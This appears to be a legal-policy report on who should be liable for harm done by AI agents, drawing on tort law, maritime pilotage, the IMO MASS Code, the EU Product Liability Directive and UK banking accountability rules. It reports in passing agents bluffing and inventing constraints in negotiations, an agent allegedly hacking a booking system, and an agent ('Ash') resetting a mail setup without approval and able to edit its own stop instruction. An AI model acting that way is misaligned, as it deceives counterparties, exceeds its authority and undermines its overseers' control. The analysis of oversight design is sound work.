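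A hospital that used an outside firm's agent to decide which patients to see first could easily meet these conditions. It could not avoid liability by having chosen a reputable supplier. The patient would still have to prove that somebody at the supplier was careless, because the duty only makes the hospital liable for the supplier's negligence. The duty would not cover a stranger whose computer the agent broke into, because the stranger was never in the hospital's care.

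Judges have sometimes held those who hire contractors liable for unusually dangerous work. In *Honeywill & Stein v Larkin* (1934), photographers set fire to a cinema's curtain with magnesium flash powder, and the company that had hired them was liable. A claimant could compare this to releasing an agent with unrestricted internet access. But in 2008 the Court of Appeal called the rule unsatisfactory and said courts should keep it as narrow as possible.

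### The ship under a compulsory pilot

Many ports require ships to take a local pilot. In the nineteenth century, an English shipowner was not liable for a collision caused solely by a compulsory pilot's negligence. The owner had not chosen the pilot and could not refuse one, so making the owner pay seemed unfair.

The defence of compulsory pilotage left the victim with a claim against the pilot, who probably could not pay. Parliament abolished the defence in the Pilotage Act 1913, with effect from 1918. Under section 16 of the Pilotage Act 1987, compulsory pilotage does not affect the liability of the owner or master for damage that the ship causes. The owner is now liable if someone navigated the ship negligently, even if that person was the pilot. The pilot's liability is capped at £1,000 plus the pilotage charge.

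American law reached a stranger compromise, in which the victim could be paid out of the value of the ship but had no claim on the owner's other assets. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court allowed a claim against the ship itself, which a court could seize and sell, although a compulsory pilot was to blame for the collision. In *Homer Ramsdell v Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), it refused to make the owner personally liable when a ship under a compulsory pilot hit a pier.

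The British rule is a useful precedent for AI agents because it doesn't make liability depend on choice or expertise. A deployer may have no say in how a developer trains or updates a model, just as a shipowner had no say in who came aboard. But the deployer still decides to run the business, takes the profit, and can buy insurance. The American approach would work badly because most agents have no asset comparable to a ship that a court could sell.

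### Dividing a loss of £900,000

When several parties are liable for the same indivisible harm, English law normally makes them jointly and severally liable. The claimant can recover the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the others. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1988), two cars hit a pedestrian who had stepped onto a crossing against the lights. The House of Lords explained that a court must first reduce the damages for the pedestrian's own fault, then divide the rest between the drivers. That division does not affect how much the pedestrian can recover.

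Suppose an AI agent causes a loss of £900,000 and the claimant is not at fault. A court puts 50% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the firm that built the agent and 20% on the firm that trained its model. Their shares are £450,000, £270,000 and £180,000. If one of them is insolvent, the others normally divide its share in proportion to their own fault. Under a purely proportionate rule, the solvent parties would pay only their own shares and the claimant would lose the insolvent party's share.

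| Insolvent party | Claimant receives if liability is joint and several | What the solvent parties pay | Claimant receives if liability is proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (50%) | £900,000 | Agent firm £540,000; model firm £360,000 | £450,000 |
| Agent firm (30%) | £900,000 | Deployer £642,857; model firm £257,143 | £630,000 |
| Model firm (20%) | £900,000 | Deployer £562,500; agent firm £337,500 | £720,000 |

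When the deployer is insolvent, the model firm pays twice its share. This looks unfair to the model firm, but it would be worse to leave the deployer's share of the loss with a claimant who did nothing wrong and had no say in which firms worked together. The model firm could also have refused to supply an uninsured deployer. This last argument is much weaker for a firm that released its model for anyone to download, since it may never have heard of the deployer.

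Some laws impose joint liability only for certain kinds of loss. When two ships collide through the fault of both, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 makes their owners jointly and severally liable for deaths and injuries, but liable only in proportion to fault for damage to the ships and the property on board. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If the loss were $600,000 in bills and $300,000 for pain, and a deployer that bore half the fault were insolvent, the claimant would receive $750,000, made up of the full $600,000 for bills and $150,000 for pain.

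### The surgeon as captain of the ship

American courts once compared surgeons to ships' masters when deciding who should pay for mistakes in an operating room. In *McConnell v Williams* (1949), an obstetrician performed a Caesarean section and asked a hospital intern to look after the baby. The intern put too much silver nitrate, a routine protection against infection, into the baby's eyes, and the child lost the sight of one eye. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the obstetrician, who did not employ the intern.

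The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania sent the case to a jury. Justice Horace Stern wrote that during an operation a surgeon is in complete charge of those assisting, as a ship's captain is of everyone on board, and that an unconscious patient needs this protection. But Stern applied the borrowed-worker rule, so the jury still had to decide whether the obstetrician had the right to control the intern.

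Courts then extended the comparison. In *Rockwell v Kaplan* (1961), the Pennsylvania court held a surgeon liable after anaesthesia staff injected a drug into an artery and the patient lost an arm as a result. Anaesthesia is a separate speciality, so the surgeon's control over the injection was largely theoretical.

The usual explanation is that patients had nobody but the surgeon worth suing. Many states gave charitable hospitals immunity from tort claims, on the theory that donors had not given their money to pay damages. A nurse or an intern could rarely pay a large award, but a surgeon could, and was usually insured.

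If this explanation is right, the doctrine should have weakened once hospitals lost their immunity, and in Pennsylvania it did. The state's Supreme Court abolished the immunity in *Flagiello v Pennsylvania Hospital* (1965). Nine years later it decided *Tonsic v Wagner*, in which a surgical team had left a clamp inside a patient and the hospital argued that its staff had been the surgeon's responsibility alone. The court linked the old rule to the abolished immunity and held that the surgeon and the hospital could both be liable, three decades before *Viasystems*.

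Texas followed a similar path. Its courts ended charitable immunity in 1971. In *Sparger v Worley Hospital* (1977), a case about a sponge left in a patient, the state's Supreme Court rejected the captain-of-the-ship doctrine as "a false special rule of agency". Surgeons would be liable for the acts of hospital staff only under the ordinary rules on control.

Other cases fit less well. West Virginia ended immunity for charitable hospitals in 1965 but did not reject the doctrine until *Thomas v Raleigh General Hospital* (1987), when its court stressed that surgeons do not control specialists in anaesthesia. A Colorado appeal court upheld the doctrine in *Ochoa v Vered* (2009), although its supposed purpose had ended long before, when patients became able to sue hospitals. Another Colorado court had used it to protect a hospital from liability for a nurse's mistake in *Krane v Saint Anthony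 Hospital Systems* (1987).

Immunity explains fairly well why courts stretched the surgeon's liability so far, but the growth of specialist teams also helps explain why they later stopped doing so. The Colorado cases suggest that if a legislature made the deployer of an AI agent the "captain" because developers were hard to sue, developers might later use the same rule as a defence. A rule that names one party should therefore state whether claims against the others survive.

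### Treating an agent like an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the person or firm in control of an AI system should be strictly liable for the harm it does, much as an employer is liable for harm done by an employee. The system is "judgment-proof", meaning that it has no money to pay damages. Victims usually cannot protect themselves from it, but the human principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. Lior also examines comparisons with products, animals and "electronic persons", and concludes that under all of them a human in control has to pay.

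These are good reasons for a legislature to adopt strict liability, but they do not show which firm is the principal when several share control. In August 2026, Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). That may well be right, because the labs know most about their models, but it differs from the usual employment case, where the firm that assigns the work pays.

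Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result without a new rule of strict liability. They argue that a court can attribute an AI system's actions to a person or company without deciding whether the system is itself a legal person, in the same way that it attributes an employee's conduct to the company. They compare an agent's instructions to an employee's job description. A deployer who tells an agent to "negotiate the best available terms" has given it a broad job and should bear the risk of how the agent does it.

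Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. They are its autonomy and initiative, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it is used. A system could meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law.

Two experiments support their argument. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a small web server despite deliberately introduced failures such as missing files and permission errors. It sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The tasks were artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how often such conduct does harm. They are more useful as evidence of what a deployer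 should expect, so a firm that gives an agent a sales target can hardly claim that the agent's bluffing was unforeseeable.

The employer comparison has already worked in a simple case. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal refused to let the airline blame a misleading chatbot as if it were a separate party. But the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to speak to its customers, so it was clear who the principal was.

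*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a harder example. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The paper argues that every human escapes liability. The user does so because they did not choose to copy anything, knew of no specific infringement and could not supervise the agents. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

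Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map the links between the people and systems involved, and use evidence such as an agent's safety features to assess how careful each person was. This could help a court divide fault, but they probably overstate the gap. In *Mersey Docks*, the Lords asked who was *entitled* to direct the crane driver, so it did not matter that nobody was directing him at the time. A firm that can restrict or stop an agent has a similar entitlement, whether or not it was watching. Copyright law has its own tests, but in an ordinary tort claim the agent's independence should protect defendants less than Mukherjee and Chang suggest.

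### Negligence and California's AB 316

For now, most American claimants will have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care requires.

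Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law needs specific changes rather than an overhaul. Many scholars argue that unpredictable systems break the chain of causation. Herbosch replies that medical negligence raises much the same difficulty, because nobody can be sure whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment.

Courts have dealt with that difficulty differently. In *Herskovits v Group Health* (1983), a delayed diagnosis cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and the Supreme Court of Washington let the claim proceed even though he would probably have died anyway. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Suppose proper monitoring would have had a 30% chance of stopping an AI agent before it did £900,000 of damage. An English court would probably award nothing for the lack of monitoring, because the damage would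 probably have happened anyway, while a court that compensated lost chances could award £270,000.

Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturer is liable for such a defect no matter how careful it was, but a claimant who alleges a design defect must usually show that a reasonable alternative existed. Under Herbosch's proposal, claimants would not have to describe a better model than the one the developer built.

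Claimants do not always need the technical details to prove fault. In Lior's example, a court could infer fault from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. The same inference should work for an agent that deletes a stranger's files, but less well for one that gives bad investment advice, because careful advisers also lose money.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

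The claimant must therefore prove the usual elements of negligence, which are a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software to save money. A car using the software accelerates towards an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by proving that the testing or design was inadequate, and the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI decided to accelerate.

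If the car's manufacturer was also at fault, California's rule on joint liability would reduce only what the company owes for the pedestrian's pain and suffering, although the same analysis suggests that damages would fall generally. The company would still owe all the medical bills and lost wages, and could seek a contribution from the manufacturer.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error, but the final text expressly preserves both foreseeability and the fault of others. The more serious criticism is that AB 316 changes little. No court had ever tested the defence it abolished, and a company barred from arguing that "the AI did it" can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the AI did, which is often the same argument in substance. That argument becomes less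 convincing as researchers produce more evidence like Gervais and Nay's of how agents get around obstacles.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but a May 2026 correction moved it a day earlier, so products launched on the 9th are covered.

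A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective.

Several rules make this easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant does not. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

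Under the Directive, firms liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, and a manufacturer owes no less when an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. Contracts and national laws cannot cap what the manufacturer owes an injured person, whereas shipowners' liability can be capped. A firm also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into service. A deployer that only uses an agent as supplied does not count as a manufacturer, so a claimant would have to sue it under another rule.

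The Directive's largest limits are on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A family whose agent deleted its photographs could therefore claim, but a small business whose agent wiped its mail software could not, nor could Hugging Face have claimed for the breach of its systems in July 2026. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for the resulting product.

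A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This is the closest the Directive comes to a defence of unforeseeability. Countries may drop the defence, and Finland plans to continue excluding it, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026).

Lanphear and colleagues found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the Directive into national law less than four months before the deadline, while twelve other countries had drafts. Finland and Sweden had removed the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty. This change might help claimants, but it might conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids countries from departing from its rules.

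### Who "accesses" a website

On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court had to decide whether a company or its user was acting when an agent visited a website. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and in March a lower court had ordered it to do so.

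Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers, because the assistant is a tool, not a person, and the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. The court lifted the order against Perplexity and sent the case back.

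Smith limited the ruling to the evidence before the court. With different evidence, Amazon could still show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself is entering Amazon's servers. Amazon would then have to prove the remaining elements of its claim, which the court did not decide. Smith also expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

A tort claim could well end differently. Under the *Mersey Docks* test, the user resembles the stevedores, who chose the cargo, while Perplexity's servers determine how to work the controls, which would point towards holding Perplexity liable. The two results are compatible because a court has good reason to read a criminal statute narrowly. Smith worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. That concern hardly arises when a court is deciding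 only who should compensate a victim.

The ruling could leave a gap when an agent does something its user never wanted. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. An American court applying the same reasoning would find that the user accessed the system without intending to break in, and might find that the company that ran the agent did not access it at all. The gym would then have to bring a negligence claim and show that someone failed to take reasonable care to prevent the hack.

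### Chains of agents

All these rules become harder to apply when one agent gives work to others. Srinivasan (2026) describes an agent built by one company that passes part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. No human chose the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. AB 316 prevents all three companies from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not determine which of them should pay. Under joint and several liability, the claimant would not have to divide the fault among the companies, but would first have to show that each one contributed to the harm. Proving this may be impossible without records of what the agents sent one another.

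Srinivasan would require a log of every handover between agents and a way to trace each agent to its developer. She also suggests that legislators could presume the developer of the coordinating agent to be primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

*Ybarra v Spangard* (1944) supports shifting the burden in this way. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. The Supreme Court of California held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments could be called on to explain what had happened. A company harmed by a chain of agents is in a similar position because the other firms hold the logs. The comparison is weaker for a firm whose agent played a tiny part in a task the firm knew nothing about, because the surgeons and nurses had all agreed to look after the same patient. The developer of the coordinating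 agent has less excuse because it designed the system that chose the other agents and could have made that system keep a record.

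## Autonomous ships and the master ashore

A rule that names an accountable person before an accident has to settle who is in charge, whereas tort law mostly decides who pays afterward. Shipping has recently had to settle who is in charge of ships with nobody on board.

In May 2026 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) by resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships on which software or people ashore do work that a crew would otherwise do, if the flag state thinks the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for those ships. The Code is not binding, so its paragraphs use "should".

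### One master at a time

Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene (Part II, paragraph 8.7.3). The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions (II/14.2.1.11). The master should be on board if anyone else is (II/14.2.1.12).

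This exception will probably cover most autonomous ships for some years. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan to leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier empty, but only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean. According to MarineLink, the industry widely regards this as the most realistic near-term form of autonomous shipping. Such a ship would still have a crew, so its master would stay on board.

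The exception also keeps a useful incentive, because a master on board shares the ship's danger, unlike one in an office. The company's safety system should preserve the master's overriding authority (II/11.2.3.5). But an employer can replace a master ashore even more easily than the tanker captain whom Chubb saw give way to a caller, because the replacement doesn't have to travel to the ship.

Several masters may serve on one voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time (II/14.2.1.13 and 14). A centre in Norway could therefore hand a ship over to one in Singapore at the end of a shift. The ship should also be controllable from only one place at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which place has control (III/18.2.5).

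These provisions deal with the "double authority" that Lushington warned about in 1860, at least within the companies that run the ship. They would not have helped Captain Mangouras much, because the Code does not limit what a coastal state can order.

### The conditions for command

The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it if necessary (II/8.7.1). They should always be ready to take over its autonomous functions (II/8.7.2). For example, if the software turns the ship to avoid a fishing boat, the operator needs to see that the software has detected the boat and which way the ship is set to pass it.

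Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take responsibility (II/8.7.4). The Code does not specify how many minutes, which is reasonable because operators have far more time when a ship is in mid-ocean than when it is in the Dover Strait.

It also provides for cases where nobody can take over in time. A ship that leaves its approved operating limits should enter a predefined "fallback state" that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment (II/8.4). Losing the connection to shore can also trigger this state (III/17.2.9). Falling back is easier for most AI agents than for a ship, which can drift onto rocks after it stops. But stopping an agent halfway through a database change can also do damage.

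When command formally passes to a centre, within a centre or between centres, the new master should have the time, resources and procedures needed to become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility (II/14.2.1.15). The ship should remain under control throughout the transfer (III/18.2.5).

Suppose the Norwegian master hands over at 06:00 and the ship hits a trawler at 06:04. The Code makes the new master responsible, but the outgoing master may have set the course and failed to mention the trawler. It would help to record the time of the handover and what the outgoing master said. The Code has no separate provision for such a record, although its general logging rules may cover it.

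**A written map of functions.** The ship's operating plan should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a human or software performs each one, who supervises it, and where they are (II/8.6.2). A summary of this division accompanies the ship's safety certificate (II/5.1.3.3). It should cover normal, abnormal and emergency situations, and let the flag state evaluate the operators' expected workload (annex 1, paragraph 2.4). Entries for a crewless ship might look like this:

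| Situation | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Software on board | Remote operator |
| Port approach | Avoiding collisions | Remote operator | Master ashore |
| Any | Changing the voyage plan | Software proposes a change | Master ashore approves it |

The last entry reflects one of the Code's strictest limits on software, which should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it (III/16.4.1.1). A similar limit would suit AI agents. Under it, Ash could have kept answering emails without asking anyone, but it would have needed Chris's approval to reset the mail setup, and Natalie's would not have been enough.

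People should be able to override a navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls (III/16.5), since an override that runs through faulty software may fail with it. For Ash, a switch outside its virtual machine would have been independent, unlike a stop instruction in its own files, which Ash could edit.

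The ship's systems should log enough detail to reconstruct its operation, including remote operations and automated decisions. Companies should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag state and accident investigators on request (II/9.10).

Keeping logs for at least 30 days is sensible for ships, because people usually notice a collision immediately, but 30 days is much too short for AI agents. Anthropic reviewed its test runs and found incidents that were months old, which it would have missed if it had deleted its logs after 30 days.

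### A name without the means

Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, who researches the law of the sea at Dalhousie University in Canada, explains why these conditions matter as much as naming someone. Da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* distinguishes the responsibility gap from a "capability gap", in which the rules name someone who lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention needed to do the job.

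Da Luz identifies four kinds of things the master needs: accurate information that makes sense, enough time to use it, clear lines of authority, and records that show afterwards whether intervention was realistically possible. The information has to let the master judge whether the software's output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for, but it doesn't have to explain every step of the computation. This standard is also useful for AI agents, because nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches an answer.

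Chris, Ash's owner, is a good example of a capability gap. Chris had the authority to restrict Ash but had no warning of the reset and no time to stop it, so naming Chris as the responsible person would not have saved the mail setup.

A capability gap can put a master in breach of a legal duty. For example, a master ashore has a duty to rescue people at sea but cannot throw them a rope. Under the Code, rescue equipment should therefore be usable without a crew, and the ship should be able to accommodate survivors safely (III/21.2). If the owner installs poor equipment, even a skilled master cannot fulfil the duty.

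The argument about how to design the job is convincing, but it leaves open what a court should do when the job is badly designed. Da Luz presents the four needs as a way to read the Code, not as a new legal test. One answer would be to make the company liable for failing to meet those needs. The UK's 2014 ISM regulations did something like this for the designated person.

### Several ships, one centre

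A capability gap is most likely where one centre looks after many ships. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Carsten Haagensen (2026) of Ocean Infinity, which operates uncrewed vessels, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which several uncrewed vessels can work at once under a single control centre. Haagensen emphasises that operators monitor the vessels and intervene when required, but does not say how many vessels each operator handles.

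The Code sets no limit on how many ships one master may have. It deals with masters who have several ships mainly through paperwork and alerts. A centre with several ships should have a separate staffing document for each, and a watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved has approved (II/5.9.4). Adding a second ship may require a review of the original approval (II/6.4.2). Screens that show alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass some to a colleague (II/13.4.2).

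Suppose one master oversees six ships, and each needs the master's full attention for ten minutes in every two hours, at random times. When one ship raises an alert, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the other five already needs the master. The real risk could be higher, since a storm or a failed satellite link can affect several ships at once.

Emergencies make the problem worse. The master and other dedicated operators should be able to take control of a ship in an emergency and keep it until the emergency is over (II/13.4.3). Someone else would then have to become master of the other five ships, and under the Code that person should first have enough time to become familiar with each of them. A centre could solve this by keeping a spare master on duty who already knows the ships, but that would reduce the savings from sharing a master. A company with thousands of AI agents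 would face the same trade-off on a much larger scale.

The Code also loosens the ISM Code's rule that one company takes on all safety duties. If the flag state agrees, a firm that runs remote centres may have its own safety system and certificates, which supplement those of the ISM company (II/11.3). This is practical because a specialist centre may serve many owners. But with two companies involved, each may assume that the other has dealt with a risk, as Anthropic and Irregular did in their security tests.

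### Liability and the meaning of "autonomous"

The master's responsibility under the Code is operational, and the Code does not determine who compensates a victim or whom a state can prosecute. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for more autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. The Committee also decided that the Code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, so it is unclear how far a master answers for a remote operator's mistake.

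Software should be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it (II/10.5). This could help a victim find a defendant, but the victim would still need a legal basis for a claim. Kasimatis lists the practical allocation of responsibility between ship, master and centre as an open question in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for the classification society DNV.

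In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), Shani Friedman of the University of Haifa doubts that the Code's central concept, autonomy, means much. The draft text Friedman worked from defined autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention, but it also required human oversight. In Friedman's view, no function could therefore be completely autonomous in practice.

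The adopted definition partly answers this objection. Equipment is autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions" (I/4.2). This allows for a person who watches the equipment and can stop it. The objection is stronger on commercial grounds, because if a qualified person must always be ready to take over, the owner still has to pay that person to watch software that may rarely need intervention. Paragraph II/14.3.4 calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but does not explain how to design them.

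Friedman also points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats marine pollution as caused by humans, so a spill caused by software alone might not count. That argument seems unlikely to succeed as a defence, because people would still have loaded the oil and sent the ship to sea.

### An accountable manager instead

Two years before the Code, Ross Macfarlane of MASSPeople, an organisation that works on autonomous shipping, suggested adopting aviation's role of "accountable manager" for ships with no captain on board. In an interview for *Accountability in an autonomous era* (Andrews, 2024), Macfarlane described this manager as responsible to the regulators for an incident anywhere in the world. Someone at the remote operations centre could hold the role.

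An accountable manager would avoid some of the problems that handovers cause. Macfarlane imagines a voyage on which the first centre lacks permission to control ships in the destination country's waters and must pass responsibility to a second centre. The master would change at that point, but one manager could answer for the whole voyage if the same company ran both centres.

A manager could also notice problems that no single master would see. If the same software fault causes near misses on four ships, each master may know about only one. Neil Salter, who chairs a group on autonomous ships at the marine engineering institute IMarEST, told Andrews that the authorities might immediately block every ship using a faulty algorithm, as in aviation. They could do so only after someone had noticed that the incidents were connected.

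But a manager who answers for a whole fleet cannot watch each ship, and could not help one that was about to hit a trawler. It is better to have both roles, with the master holding operational responsibility and the manager owing regulators an explanation. The manager should be senior enough to pay for more operators or suspend a service, since a shift supervisor given the title would also have a capability gap.

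### The road to a binding code

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) schedules work on a mandatory version to start in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's report of the May session. The Committee kept the 2032 target but accepted that it might have to change.

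Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary Code. In May, the working group ran out of time to design this phase and left the work for the Committee's next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists that session for 14 to 18 December, so there was no result as of 6 December.

Da Luz wants the trials to cover handovers between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the software under time pressure. Failed interventions and near misses may reveal more than routine voyages, because they show when a master's authority fails in practice. Companies have little reason to report these failures voluntarily. The draft instructions for the December working group include a standard reporting template, and regulators will learn much more from it if it covers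 failed overrides as well as accidents.

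## Rules that name a person in banking, transport and AI

The MASS Code gives every autonomous ship a master but does not settle what a prosecutor or regulator would have to prove against a master who fails in their duties. British banking law, by contrast, makes banks name the executives who run them and sets out what a regulator must prove against one. Regulators have enforced it since 2016.

### The Senior Managers Regime

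The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime in March 2016 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. It applies to a bank's most senior roles, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of operations, and later spread to most other financial firms. Each person needs approval before they start from a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England.

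With each application, the firm sends a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business the person will be in charge of. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regime makes sure that firms identify the right decision-makers and that these people know what they answer for. The statement would have been useful in the Herald case, because a bank can't easily argue that nobody was in charge of something after telling the regulator who was.

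To hold a senior manager accountable when a firm breaks a rule, the regulator must prove that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time and did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally required the manager to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, as UK law still requires of a ship's designated person, but it moved the burden to the regulator in 2016. Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, one of which requires them to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively.

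By July 2024, after more than eight years, the regulators had successfully concluded only three cases against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, according to JD Supra. All three ended in fines:

| Year | Senior manager | Failing | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | £642,430 |
| 2023 | Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | Did not properly supervise a computer supplier | £81,620 |
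| 2024 | Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank | Did not control the bank's large exposures | £118,808 |

The TSB case is the closest to AI agents. In April 2018 the bank moved about five million customers to a new computer system, which a sister company, Sabis, had built and would run. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts properly. The PRA objected that Abarca had relied on Sabis's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB checked them properly. The PRA did not expect him to have found the faults himself. A manager who deploys an agent because the developer's safety report looks good would be in much the same position as Abarca.

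TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca. His personal fine added very little money, so its value was in showing other executives that they still have to supervise a system they buy from someone else.

Hunter's case shows a weakness in naming people by role. JD Supra notes that at various times he performed some or all of the duties of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer. A chief risk officer is supposed to challenge the chief executive, which is difficult when one person does both jobs.

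The fact that there have been only three cases is hard to interpret. Managers may behave better because they know their names are on file, or regulators may find it too hard to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because a well-advised manager can produce years of minutes and emails showing concern. The PRA reports a wide belief that the regime has made firms safer, though it is assessing its own rules. The regime is also useful when no case is brought, because a supervisor worried about a bank's software knows whom to call.

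Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to make a decision that causes a bank to fail. A prosecutor has to prove that the manager knew the decision could cause the failure and that their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Nobody appears to have been convicted of this offence.

Individuals are still a minority of the FCA's targets. Of the 23 enforcement operations it opened between June and December 2025, six were solely about individuals, who were not necessarily senior managers, according to Mondaq. Linklaters reports that the FCA closed 36 cases of all kinds in 2025/26 and took enforcement action in 20 of them.

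The government is now loosening the regime. The reform began with a call for evidence in March 2023, and detailed consultations followed in July 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The regulators made the first changes in April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to statements of responsibilities, criminal record checks and the twelve-week rule, which covers what a firm must do when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly.

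Larger changes need legislation. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out government plans to reduce the number of senior management functions and take the Certification Regime out of statute. That regime requires firms to check every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do them. According to Mondaq, the government also wants to remove the statutory rules on statements of responsibilities. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July 2026 and was expected to receive final approval by the end of the year.

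Ending the annual checks looks like a reasonable saving. The statement of responsibilities matters more because it connects a failure to a person, so letting firms go back to vague statements would be a mistake. The regulators can keep the requirement in their own rulebooks. The FCA expected to consult on the next round of changes before the end of 2026.

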